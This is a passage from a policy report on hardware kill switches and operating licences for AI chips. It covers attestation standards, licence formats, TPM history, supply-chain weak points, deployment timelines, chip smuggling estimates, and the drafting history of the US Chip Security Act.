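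Remote attestation needs agreed roles as well as agreed messages. In 2023 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published an architecture that separates these roles. The attester, here the chip, produces signed evidence about itself. The verifier compares that evidence with reference values from the maker. The relying party acts on the verifier's result, for instance by issuing a licence. An authoriser would therefore not need to understand every maker's firmware, and a laboratory that neither sells chips nor issues licences could act as the verifier.

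NIST, the US standards agency, published guidelines on firmware resilience in 2018. Under these, makers should protect firmware from unauthorised changes, detect any that happen anyway, and restore a good version. A kill switch complicates the last step because, if the stored backup lacks the licence check, an operator could damage the firmware on purpose and restore a version that lets the chip run without permission. The backup would need the same licence check and rollback protection as the version it replaces.

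AI accelerators use these standards unevenly. NVIDIA's H100 uses SPDM when it handles confidential data, so that software on the server can check the GPU before sending it anything. The H100 went on sale before Caliptra had a finished design, and relies on NVIDIA's own root of trust. AMD has said it plans to build Caliptra into its products. Google put its own Titan security chips in its servers before it helped start OpenTitan. Makers publish far less about their security hardware than about speed, so outsiders can't tell which standards some accelerators use.

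### What a licence standard would have to settle

None of these standards defines a licence to operate an AI chip. The format of such a licence would have to fix the unit of use, which is harder than it sounds. Petrie's firmware design counts clock cycles, but newer chips do more in each cycle. In 16-bit arithmetic, an A100 can perform at most about 221,000 operations per cycle and an H100 about 541,000. Petrie's example licence of 10^15 cycles would therefore allow:

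A100: 10^15 × 221,000 = 2.2 × 10^20 operations

H100: 10^15 × 541,000 = 5.4 × 10^20 operations

The H100's owner would get almost two and a half times as much computing from the same licence. If every maker also chose its own unit, an authoriser could not treat competing products equally or add up the computing it had allowed.

The format must also name a signature algorithm, and this choice determines how much data a site has to receive. A site with 100,000 chips and 1,000 security blocks on each would need 100 million licences at every renewal. A typical ECDSA signature takes up 64 bytes. One made with ML-DSA, a US standard meant to resist quantum computers, takes up at least 2,420:

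100 million × 64 bytes = 6.4 gigabytes

100 million × 2,420 bytes = 242 gigabytes

In November 2024, the NSA advised that TPMs should move to quantum-resistant cryptography, and licence checkers would face the same pressure to switch. Switching would affect Petrie's blocks most, because he sized them for ECDSA.

If several authorisers share control, they also need a key ceremony, a scripted and witnessed procedure for creating and using the signing keys. The organisation that manages the internet's domain names has held such ceremonies since 2010. It films them, and at least three of the seven volunteers assigned to a site must take part. For AI chips, the parties would have to settle who attends, how to replace a missing signatory, and whether to sign separately or produce one joint signature. With a joint signature, the chip can be simpler because it has only one signature to check. The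 Internet Research Task Force, the IETF's research counterpart, published a joint-signature method called FROST in 2024, but it does not produce the ECDSA signatures that Petrie's blocks are designed to check. Chipmakers would all need the same ceremony, because an agreement covering all their chips would be only as secure as the most careless maker.

The published designs differ on what should happen when a licence lapses. Petrie's chip halts, while RAND's would slow to 1 per cent of its normal speed. In a large training run, chips exchange results after every step, so one slow chip can hold back thousands of others. Data centres already use software to work around broken hardware. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a note from the law firm Wiley, quotes draft NIST guidance on systems that save work in progress and bypass faulty machines. Such software would need a standard signal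 to distinguish a lapsed licence from a fault. A specification would also have to define the warning period, whether the chip may save its work, and which functions always stay on, including the one that accepts a new licence. If chipmakers decided these things separately, buyers would favour the chips with the mildest penalty, and makers would have a reason to keep weakening theirs.

Tests of tamper resistance exist for small security devices. The US standard FIPS 140-3 and the related international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, set levels of protection for modules that hold cryptographic keys. But an AI chip containing a highly rated module could still run without a licence if an attacker disconnected the module. In a similar bypass in 2021, the security firm Dolos Group read a laptop's disk-encryption key as it crossed the motherboard from the tamper-resistant trusted platform module (TPM),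 without attacking the TPM itself.

A licence test would therefore have to cover the whole product and specify how much time, how much money and how many sample chips the testers get. The time allowed can decide the result. In 2010 the researcher Christopher Tarnovsky reported extracting secrets from a TPM after six months of work, so the same chip might have passed a one-month test. All makers would need the same test, because a government could hardly offer export privileges to a chip that had passed an easier one.

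An audit log should let outsiders find out whether an authoriser has favoured or punished anyone. Certificate Transparency, which the IETF published in 2013, is a useful precedent from the web. Its public logs record the certificates browsers use to recognise genuine sites. Nobody can delete an entry without being detected, and a site's owner can search for certificates issued without permission. A similar log could record chip licences, and a chip could reject any licence that lacked proof of an entry.

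Refusals are harder to log, because the authoriser might not answer. The operator would need a signed receipt for each request to prove later that it had asked. A fully public log would also reveal how many chips each company runs, so the standard would have to hide these counts from competitors while letting auditors see them. A cloud provider with three brands of chip would want a single log format, and an auditor would need one to compare how the authoriser had treated each brand.

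Engineers can make it possible to appeal a refused licence, though they can't decide who should win. The standard for website certificates already includes codes for why a certificate was cancelled, including one for a temporary hold. A licence standard could define similar codes for refusals, a deadline for the reply, and a short temporary licence that keeps the chip running during the review. Every maker's chips would have to accept that temporary licence, because otherwise an operator's chance of staying in business during an appeal would depend on which brand it had bought.

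### How the Trusted Platform Module spread

The TPM is the best example of a security chip that went from an unpopular idea to a near-universal part, which took about 22 years. Intel began alone in the mid-1990s with a programme to put similar functions inside its main chips, and as a first step gave the Pentium III a readable serial number. The public reacted badly, and Anderson (2003), in *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, suggests that this led Intel to pause and "seek safety in numbers" by forming a consortium. Intel, Microsoft, IBM, Compaq and Hewlett-Packard founded the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance in October 1999, and more than 70 companies joined in the first month. The alliance became the Trusted Computing Group in 2003, the year the first widely used version of the TPM appeared.

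Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, thought the technology would transfer control of a PC from its owner to whoever wrote its software. He expected software companies to encrypt customers' documents so that only their own programs could open them, and courts to order the remote deletion of files. He also warned that whoever controlled the system would hold enormous power. Critics now say much the same of a licence authoriser. US Senator Fritz Hollings introduced a bill to make the technology compulsory in consumer electronics, but it failed.

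By then the designers had already given up some control. Anderson noted that an early version supervised the computer's start-up, while the 2003 version only recorded what had started and withheld keys if the record was wrong. A computer that failed the check could still run other programs.

The US military then became an important customer. In March 2006 the Army bought Dell and Gateway laptops with TPMs before it had fully integrated the software that used the chips, according to Nextgov's *Army requires security hardware for all PCs* (2006). The Army was about to require TPMs in all new computers but had no plans to add them to old ones. In July 2007 the Department of Defense's *Encryption of Sensitive Unclassified Data at Rest on Mobile Computing Devices* (2007) applied the rule to the whole department. New servers, desktops, laptops and handheld devices had to include a TPM wherever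 one was available, and anyone who bought a device without one had to justify it in writing.

It is hard to say how much this purchasing power mattered, because Nextgov also reported a forecast by the research firm IDC, made before the department-wide rule, that 80 per cent of laptops would have a TPM by 2009. The military's orders probably strengthened a trend that the consortium had already started. They also showed that a buyer can require the hardware years before having much use for it.

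Microsoft took several years to make TPM 2.0 a requirement for Windows. It planned to require TPM 2.0 in certified Windows computers from January 2015, but made it optional in December 2014 and didn't require it in new models until July 2016. In June 2021 it announced that Windows 11, released that October, would require TPM 2.0. Most recent PCs could comply by then, although many owners had to turn the TPM on in their computer's settings.

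Suspicion of the TPM faded partly because most of the uses critics feared did not appear. Richard Stallman, the free-software campaigner who called trusted computing "treacherous computing", said in 2015 that the TPMs then in PCs were not dangerous, because companies had failed to use them for copy protection. A kill switch cannot ease suspicion in this way, because its purpose is to override the owner. The TPM's history is more encouraging for the components a kill switch would rely on, such as a common root of trust that makers install first and find uses for later.

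Opponents of kill switches can also cite the TPM's history. The TPM was optional for most people until nearly everyone had one, and then Microsoft required it for Windows 11. The NSA now recommends TPMs for tracking equipment and checking supply chains, and such uses may become Defense Department requirements, according to its 2024 guidance. A buyer who accepts a dormant licence checker in an AI chip would have good reason to ask who could activate it and whether activating it would require a new law.

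### Who could write the standard?

An industry consortium, NIST, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or a new treaty body could each develop the missing standards. The table compares them on speed, openness and how likely China would be to accept the result.

| Host | Speed | Openness | Acceptability to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry consortium | About four years from the first TPM alliance to a widely used chip | Members write the rules, but can publish the design | Low if American companies dominate |
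| NIST | Seven months from a one-day workshop to its report, with any standard still to come | Usually publishes free drafts and invites comments | Low, because it is a US agency |
| ISO | Less than two years to adopt the finished TPM 2.0, probably longer from scratch | National bodies vote, and many texts cost money | Better, because China has a vote |
| Treaty body | Slowest, because governments must first create it | Depends on the treaty | Best, if China helps to found it |

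NIST has the technical staff and has begun related work. On 26 January 2026, it held a workshop on secure hardware, intended to start a national discussion about security throughout a chip's life. NIST's *Workshop Report on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware into Standards* (2026) lists the participants' priorities, including common terms, ways to establish trust between different makers' products, and guidance for AI hardware. Rekhi, Goren and Guo (2026), in *Workshop on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware Into Standards*, add that procurement requirements could reduce the economic barriers, which is roughly what the Defense Department tried with the TPM.

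NIST is part of the Commerce Department, as is BIS, which enforces the chip export controls against China. Chinese officials would therefore have an obvious reason to distrust a licence standard from NIST, even if its engineers wrote all of it in public.

ISO approval would help, but it did not get the TPM accepted everywhere. ISO adopted version 1.2 in 2009, yet China developed its own security chips and reportedly banned foreign TPMs, which later caused problems for people installing Windows 11 there. Lenovo sold computers with a Chinese alternative, the Hengzhi chip, whose specifications were still unpublished in 2006. TPM 2.0 made agreement easier by letting makers choose among encryption methods, including Chinese ones. A licence standard could offer the same choice, although each additional method would take up space in the checker and give attackers something else to examine.

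ISO standards can also fall behind the specifications they are based on. The Trusted Computing Group had issued a new revision of TPM 2.0 by March 2025, but ISO's current edition dates from 2015, and its replacement reached the draft stage only in 2026. Several generations of AI chips would come out during a delay of that length.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that governing AI will probably require a multilateral body with a role like the International Atomic Energy Agency's. Such a body could decide who holds the keys, which an engineering group has no authority to do. The atomic agency was founded in 1957, more than three years after President Eisenhower proposed it, and an AI body would need agreement between governments that are currently competing over the chips.

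Different bodies could do different parts of the standards work. Petrie and colleagues want the guarantee processor to be standardised and open source, but leave open who sets its rules, from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. A licence standard could likewise define the messages without naming the authorisers. A consortium could then write the format, NIST could develop the tests, ISO could adopt both, and governments could negotiate control of the keys later. The consortium would have to allow for different outcomes of that negotiation from the start, because if its first chips could check only one country's signature, a later treaty could not make them require five.

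### The industry's call for a review

On 21 July 2025, seven trade associations asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the Chip Security Act, the bill on tracking exported chips. They included the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and CTIA, the wireless association that had opposed kill switches in phones a decade earlier. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes their request for a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" before any legislation. The associations wanted NIST to lead the review and said Congress should require particular technologies only as a last resort.

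For location tracking, the evidence suggests that the review was more of a delay than a precondition. Researchers had already demonstrated the method on NVIDIA's H100 chips. Transformer reports estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that the firmware update might cost less than a million dollars and that the system could be ready in as little as six months. It would need between 100 and 500 trusted servers at about $25,000 a year each:

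100 × $25,000 = $2.5 million a year

500 × $25,000 = $12.5 million a year

These are small sums for an industry that sells hundreds of billions of dollars of chips a year. NVIDIA then built tracking software without waiting for a NIST standard, and announced in November 2026 that it would make some foreign cloud companies use it. In their letter, the associations set no deadline for the review and did not say what result would satisfy them. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) still described the bill's security features as "complex, costly, and unproven".

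The associations reasonably argued that a demonstration in controlled conditions reveals little about how the check would perform across tens of millions of chips, some of them held by people trying to defeat it. NVIDIA would not elaborate to Reuters on whether its own software could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America. TechNet says standards work could examine conflicts with other countries' data laws, which an engineering trial would miss. Independent assessments have begun to appear, including *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report on the viability and cost-effectiveness of location checks from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

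Operating licences need new standards before they can be adopted, because existing ones do not supply a licence format, a rule for what happens when a licence lapses, or a test. A ping can instead use identity keys and attestation that NVIDIA's chips already have. The Chip Security Act as introduced treated pings and licences separately. According to CSIS, it put off more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study.

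Congress could pass a law before a standard is finished. It could fund the work, set a deadline, and apply the requirement once an approved test existed, much as the Defense Department required TPMs only where they were available. An open-ended review favours whoever benefits from the present rules, but a deadline might push officials to approve a weak test. Bill Foster plans a bill for the new year that would require somebody to verify an advanced GPU's licence before the chip could connect, Newsroom America reports. If it passed, every maker would need to know what a valid licence looks like.

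## What in the supply chain slows adoption?

Even with an agreed licence format, an operating licence can restrain only chips that check for one. A chip maker needs help from companies in several countries to build in that check, and any of them could weaken it. The new chips then have to outnumber those already in use, which run without a licence.

### From design to disposal

| Step | Who must cooperate, and where | What a dishonest party could do |
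|---|---|---|
| Design and verification | NVIDIA, AMD, Google and other designers, mostly in the United States | Leave part of the chip working without a licence, or hide a way to stop it |
| Masks | Foundries and specialist mask makers, mainly in Taiwan, Japan and the United States | Add a public key of their own |
| Foundry | Mainly TSMC in Taiwan, with Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States as alternatives | Alter the circuit, or make extra chips in secret |
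| Packaging | TSMC and contract packagers, with memory mostly from South Korea | Fit a false security processor |
| Key loading | The designer or its testing contractor, often in Taiwan | Copy identity keys, or register false ones |
| Server assembly | Mostly Taiwanese manufacturers, with factories in several countries | Leave out seals, or divert chips before anyone registers them |
| Resale | Distributors and resellers anywhere | Report a false buyer |
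| Disposal | Data centre owners and recyclers anywhere | Report chips as scrapped and sell them |

Chip designers routinely buy ready-made circuits from other firms and fit them into their chips, so *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* treats adding security blocks as standard procedure. The blocks must not slow the circuits around them, so Petrie would put them where signals have time to spare. Engineers would then have to trace every route data can take through the chip and confirm that several blocks guard each one. If they missed a route, the chip's owner could rewrite programs to use only that route. A dishonest designer could also leave a route unguarded on purpose, and would know better than any auditor where it could be hidden.

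Foundries make outside auditing harder by keeping the details of their manufacturing processes secret. The hardware blog bunnie studios describes an open alternative from Google and the company eFabless that let anyone inspect a design down to its transistors, but only for old processes of 90 to 180 nanometres. Cramium, which was planning a 22-nanometre security chip, wanted to publish as much as it could but had to stay within its foundry's confidentiality agreement. Leading AI chips use processes much finer than 22 nanometres. To audit one, a rival government would have to rely on auditors who had signed such an agreement, or persuade the foundry to relax it.

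The foundry prints each layer of the chip from a mask, a plate carrying that layer's pattern. In Petrie's main design, the authoriser's public key is part of that pattern. If the design had room for several keys, a dishonest mask maker could add one of its own. Genuine licences would still work, so the chip would pass ordinary tests, but whoever held the extra key could license any chip made with that mask.

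Masks also complicate Petrie's advice to use a different key for each batch of chips, because at least one mask would have to change with every batch. The maker could avoid this by writing the key into one-way fuses after manufacture, but Petrie prefers fixed wiring because somebody might load the wrong key into the fuses, by accident or on purpose.

A foundry could also help to enforce a mandate by refusing to make AI chips that lack the switch. Few companies could do this. Ansari cites a count of fewer than two dozen plants making chips finer than 14 nanometres in 2023. A foundry that secretly made extra chips would gain little under a licensing scheme, since the authoriser could refuse licences to any chip missing from its register. Secret production would, however, defeat a treaty that relied only on counting chips.

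Packaging joins the processor to its memory. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series from a research group that tracks the AI industry, packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited production in 2025 more than the processors did. A sealed enclosure or an extra security processor would add work to packaging, so it might reduce the number of chips a maker could ship, as well as raising the cost of each. Petrie suggests hiding some security blocks inside the memory stacks, where an attacker would struggle to reach them, but the memory makers would then have to cooperate too.

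Each chip also needs an identity key for attestation and location checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls protecting this key the main security issue for location checks, because anyone who copied it could make another machine answer in the chip's place. A chip might instead derive its key from tiny differences in its circuits, so that nobody in the factory handled it, but Ansari says this technique needs more research. Somebody would still have to record the matching public key, and could record a different machine's key instead.

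After key loading, the main problem is keeping track of the chips. Scher and Thiergart propose locating them at a known starting point, such as the plant that makes them, and monitoring them from then on. A register that started only at the first sale would miss chips that disappeared during server assembly. False reports by later resellers or owners would matter less, because the chip would soon need a new licence. A chip made before kill switches were introduced would not need a licence, so a dishonest recycler could sell it to someone who wanted to avoid licensing.

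### How long would it take?

CNAS's 2024 estimate of 18 months to four years covers development only. Ansari, citing the same report, adds four more years for the chips to become sufficiently widespread:

1.5 + 4 = 5.5 years

4 + 4 = 8 years

If leading firms started now, they would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Petrie and Aarne's separate ranges for designing a feature and replacing older chips add up to a similar 3.7 to 7.9 years. But Aarne co-wrote both estimates, so the similarity is only weak evidence that they are right.

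The chip design cycle causes part of the delay. Once a designer has sent a chip to the foundry, any change to the circuit requires new masks and another round of manufacturing and testing. NVIDIA has already begun shipping its newest generation, Rubin, so a switch in the silicon would have to wait for a later generation. A fast design team can shorten the cycle, as OpenAI's did with Jalapeño, but a shorter cycle does not solve the harder problem of protecting the switch against physical attack.

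Firmware is quicker because the chips already exist. Like Petrie, CNAS would start with firmware, on chips exported to places where smuggling is likely. It would then make chips tamper-evident and work towards tamper-proof hardware in later generations. Forecasting AI Futures' *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* estimates that the firmware stage would take months. It also gives a low-confidence estimate that work by companies such as Tamper Sec and Earendil might shorten the harder stages by about a year.

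Equipment could be added to data centres without waiting for new AI chips. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably design and test one kind of flexHEG in under two years and retrofit it to existing chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes building simple, single-purpose verification hardware and installing it in data centres. It finds that this could make agreements on data-centre AI checkable within a few years if governments made a serious effort, though the hardware would not by itself stop a chip. Installing either the flexHEG or the verification hardware requires access to the building, so both could work under a treaty or with a cooperative cloud provider, but not for smuggled chips.

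### The chips already in use

Fast growth helps a new feature spread. Suppose the world's total AI computing capacity multiplies by *g* each year, every new chip has the switch from some date onwards, and nobody retires an old chip. After *n* years, capacity is *g*^*n* times what it was at the start, and only the original amount lacks the switch. The share that has it is therefore:

1 − *g*^(−*n*)

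If computing capacity doubles every year, the capacity added over two years makes up 75 per cent of the total. Actual growth has been faster. In November 2026, Li reported in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year.

| Years of universal fitting | Share with the switch if *g* = 2 | Share with the switch if *g* = 2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 62% |
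| 2 | 75% | 85% |
| 3 | 88% | 94% |
| 4 | 94% | 98% |

Growth in AI computing capacity may be slowing. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* had put average growth since 2022 at 3.3-fold a year. According to Epoch AI, the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023.

The switch would spread faster when measured by its share of the capacity to run AI agents. Li also found that this capacity had grown 4.6-fold in a year, because newer chips are better at this work than their raw speed suggests. At that rate, 95 per cent of it would have the switch after two years.

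These percentages make the problem look smaller than it is, because the old chips keep working while their share falls. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. Growth of 2.6-fold gives:

20 million × 2.6 = 52 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026

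*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) gives July figures that imply a similar total, about 44 million H100 equivalents. More than 60 very large data centres, some still under construction, had the equivalent of about 12 million H100s, or roughly 27 per cent of the world's deployed AI computing.

If universal fitting began tomorrow, about 52 million H100-equivalents would therefore remain without a switch. That is some thirty times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. But fitting cannot begin tomorrow, and the unfitted stock will keep growing until it does:

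| When universal fitting begins | Capacity without a switch if *g* = 2 | Capacity without a switch if *g* = 2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 52 million | 52 million |
| After 18 months | 147 million | 218 million |
| After 4 years | 832 million | 2.4 billion |

The last figure is probably too high. Epoch AI expected annual investment in AI computing to approach $1 trillion in 2026. The largest cloud companies have been raising their investment by about 70 per cent a year, and four more years of growth at that rate would take the total past $8 trillion a year. Even at the slower growth rate, the longest development time would leave sixteen times as much computing capacity without kill switches as there is today.

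Retiring old chips would reduce these totals only slowly. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* leaves retirements out of its estimates because chips generally last several years and recent sales make up most of the stock. Owners also have good reason to keep old chips running. The price of renting a GPU rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, and *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for the text AI models process was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Once new chips needed licences, an old chip that didn't need one might sell for more than its speed alone would justify.

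Better algorithms make old chips more dangerous as well as more useful. The CNAS working paper points out that, as chips and algorithms improve, a developer needs less hardware to build a model with a given dangerous ability. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, for example, then in two years today's 52 million H100-equivalents could do as much as 468 million could with today's methods. New chips would benefit equally, so the share of useful work done on chips with a switch would not change. But if the aim is to keep developers from building a model with a particular ability, the total amount of work that chips without a switch can do matters more than the share.

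The owner of a few old chips may only need to adapt an existing model rather than train one from scratch. Ansari cites work finding that this process, called fine-tuning, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train the model. Scattered owners could also pool their chips. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) across several continents over ordinary internet connections. In one project, the machines exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether these methods can keep up with the most advanced models.

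Most of the old chips are easy to find. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the computing sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. A US law could therefore reach most of the stock through a few companies, using firmware updates or inspections. If those shares still hold, about 15 million H100-equivalents belong to owners other than these five companies, and about 5 million are in China, which is three times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

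### Is the opportunity closing?

Ansari argues that governments can require switches only while a few companies in friendly countries make nearly all advanced chips, and that this period may last no longer than developing and deploying the switches would take. The latest figures show that production is still very concentrated:

- **NVIDIA** supplied about 65.5 per cent of the AI computing that the five leading designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*.
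- **TSMC** makes most of the chips in AI data centres. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives no exact share, but CSIS put the company's share of all advanced semiconductors above 90 per cent in 2023.
- **Huawei** shipped the equivalent of 132,000 H100s in that quarter, about 3 per cent of the five companies' total.

NVIDIA's share may have changed since. Google was second in that quarter, with 976,000 H100-equivalents. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped about 2 million in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter's total, according to Epoch AI. A shift toward Google would weaken NVIDIA's position but do little harm to a US mandate, because Google is also American, though a government would have to deal with more designers.

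Huawei's growth is a bigger concern, but it starts from a low 3 per cent. If the other companies' shipments kept growing 2.5-fold a year, Huawei's would have to grow about 4.2-fold a year to reach 20 per cent in four years. Experts disagree about China's prospects. Ansari cites one assessment that China is "years if not decades" from making advanced chips without foreign help, and another that its newest designs are approaching recent Western ones.

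A small market share could still be enough to undermine a kill switch. At its late-2025 rate, Huawei would need just over three years to ship as much computing power as OpenAI had then. A Chinese developer with priority access to those chips could do serious work without an American licence, even if Huawei never won a customer abroad.

How much China's chip production matters depends on the purpose of the switch. The United States could require switches in its own data centres regardless of what Huawei makes. Export controls would be weakened most, because they work only if a buyer who is refused a licence cannot buy chips elsewhere. Overly strict controls may also lead China to develop its own chips sooner, as the rival country does in a game-theoretic model that Ansari cites. A treaty would have to cover Chinese factories in any case, so the switch would depend more on China's consent than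 on TSMC's dominance, although growth in Chinese production would make inspectors' work harder.

Nobody has estimated when the opportunity will close, so Ansari's comparison with development times is hard to test. The growing number of chips without kill switches is a more certain reason to hurry. CNAS suggested that governments could require the security features early and leave them unused until needed. Adding them too hastily would risk building flaws into millions of chips. But at the current growth rate, waiting another year would add about 83 million H100-equivalents that need no permission to run, more than all the AI computing sold so far.

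## What have governments required so far?

No government is known to require a kill switch in AI chips. The United States controls the chips mainly through export licences, which are easy to confuse with operating licences. An export licence is legal permission for a company to ship a chip to a particular buyer. The chip cannot check whether this permission exists, so a smuggled chip works as well as a legally exported one.

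The Chip Security Act would put some of that checking into practice. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025, and their first version could have led to a mandatory kill switch within three years. Later versions focus on locating chips without disabling them. The annual defence bill, whose text was released on 8 December 2026, now includes language from the Act but is not yet law.

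### How much smuggling is there?

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of CNAS estimated in June 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024. Their middle figure was 140,000. At the $25,000 per chip that Burga used for an H100, that comes to:

140,000 × $25,000 = $3.5 billion

A month later, the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of NVIDIA's chips had reached China in three months of 2025, or $4 billion a year at that rate. The two figures are similar, but both are uncertain. The top of the CNAS range is more than twenty times the bottom. If the middle figure is right, the $160 million smuggling network that prosecutors uncovered handled less than 5 per cent of a year's trade.

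On the middle estimate, a year of smuggling may have brought China about as much computing power as Huawei shipped in the last quarter of 2025. That is enough to help a few Chinese developers a great deal but too little to supply a whole industry.

Individual cases seem to have influenced Congress more than the estimates did. In March 2026, prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, on charges of diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act a week later, and Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the indictment had made the bill more urgent.

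### The Act as introduced

The May 2025 text, archived as AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), had two stages. The first would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification in every advanced AI chip before it was exported or transferred within a foreign country. Exporters would also have had to tell BIS promptly if they learned that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering.

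The second stage went much further. Within a year, Commerce had to study additional mechanisms, including "methods to modify the functionality" of chips that someone had acquired illegally. That phrase is broad enough to cover slowing a chip or stopping it altogether. If Commerce found any mechanism appropriate, it then had to require it within another two years:

1 year + 2 years = 3 years

The bill did not mention kill switches, but it would have let officials decide, without another vote in Congress, whether to have one.

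The first stage was more limited. It called for techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day the law was enacted, so Commerce could have required only technology that already existed. Location checks qualified, but an operating licence did not, because nobody had shown one working on an AI chip. The phrase has stayed in the bill throughout and predates the Semiconductor Industry Association's 2026 complaint that tracking might be infeasible, so it was not a concession to that complaint.

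### How the requirements became milder

Two months later, a marked-up version, the US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), changed most of this. It doubled the first deadline to a year and let inspections or a company's own certificates replace a technical check. It apparently deleted the study of disabling illicit chips and another on ways to verify what work a chip was doing. It also added a clause stating that nothing in the Act directed Commerce to require a kill switch.

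The draft is dated 15 July 2025, shortly before the trade associations' letter, China's summons to NVIDIA and David Reber's post against kill switches, so the clause cannot have been a response to any of them. Companies may still have asked for it in private. Rehman assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. This is plausible, but the drafts do not record who wanted each change.

A US House of Representatives (2025) text dated 29 August required each exported chip to have a mechanism that "permits location verification." By March 2026, the committee's version instead called for reliable evidence of whether someone had illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern", and it let the Commerce Department choose how to get that evidence. Under this version, moving a chip from one friendly country to another would no longer matter much.

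The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved this version on 26 March. *Chip Security Act*, a wtfvote.us page that tracks the bill, records a vote of 42 to 0, while Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote. Support was broad in either case. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), its chairman, Brian Mast, presented the bill as a way to export advanced chips with confidence that the Chinese military would not get them. Members could therefore vote for it without opposing exports.

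Under the bill, Commerce could have accepted periodic inspections alone, but some supporters described it as stricter than that. *Pass the Chip Security Act*, an opinion article the Washington Examiner published after the vote, said the bill would require location verification for advanced chips.

In June 2026, Huizenga offered the most detailed version, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an addition to the House's defence bill. The table compares it with the two versions from 2025.

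| | May 2025 bill | July 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First deadline | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Accepted checks | Location verification | Inspections, company certificates, pings or other location checks | Inspections, company attestations, pings or other reliable evidence |
| Study of disabling illicit chips | Yes | Apparently deleted | No |
| Further mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |
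| Clause on kill switches | None | No duty to require one | No duty to require one |

Under the amendment, Commerce would report to Congress within 210 days on which mechanisms it favoured, propose rules within 270 days and issue final rules within a year. It could set different rules for different regions and companies. It could also waive the requirements, with 30 days' notice to Congress, if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, conflicted with national security and left a problem with foreign chips that other export powers had failed to solve.

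The rules would apply only to chips designed or marketed for data centres, so gaming cards would be exempt. They would not apply to chips inside the United States, and they appear not to apply to chips already abroad unless someone re-exports them or transfers them to a new owner.

Waiting for the rules would therefore have a lasting cost. At the growth rate in the previous section, companies will add about 83 million H100-equivalents over the next year. About 18 per cent of AI computing sold since 2022 went to countries other than the United States and China. If that share holds:

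18% × 83 million = 15 million H100-equivalents

That much computing power could go abroad before the checks became compulsory. Rehman notes that Commerce can act before the deadlines, and he wants people to press the department to do so.

### What the kill-switch clause leaves open

Under the clause, nothing in the June amendment directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing here would mean making a chip stop or slow down outside a permitted area. This combines a location check with a kill switch, so the drafters had evidently considered the combination and declined to require it.

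Declining to require something is different from forbidding it. The same amendment tells Commerce to look again at the mechanisms within two years, and then every year for three years. These reviews would cover ways to prevent tampering and "any other method" that Commerce considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. An operating licence is a method of preventing unauthorised use. Commerce could then require an improved mechanism within two years of completing a review:

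First review: 2 + 2 = 4 years after enactment

Last review: 5 + 2 = 7 years after enactment

If the amendment had become law in December 2026, an official who wanted operating licences could have tried to require them at any time until about the end of 2033.

A chip maker would object that Congress clearly did not intend this, and the clause would be its best evidence. But it might struggle to get a judge to hear the argument, because the amendment would apply the administrative rules of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which shield export-control decisions from most ordinary court challenges. Another clause preserves all of Commerce's other enforcement powers. The main protection against a kill switch would be political, since Commerce would have to tell Congress which improved mechanisms it had in mind, and Congress could object.

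The amendment specifies that it does not direct Commerce to mandate location checks that need physical changes to hardware. Officials who followed that guidance would rely on firmware and the security features already in today's chips.

### The defence bill of December 2026

Congress passes a defence bill nearly every year, so sponsors often attach measures to it that might not pass alone. Senate leaders planned in July 2026 to add the Chip Security Act to their version of the defence bill, along with two other bills on China's access to chips, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026).

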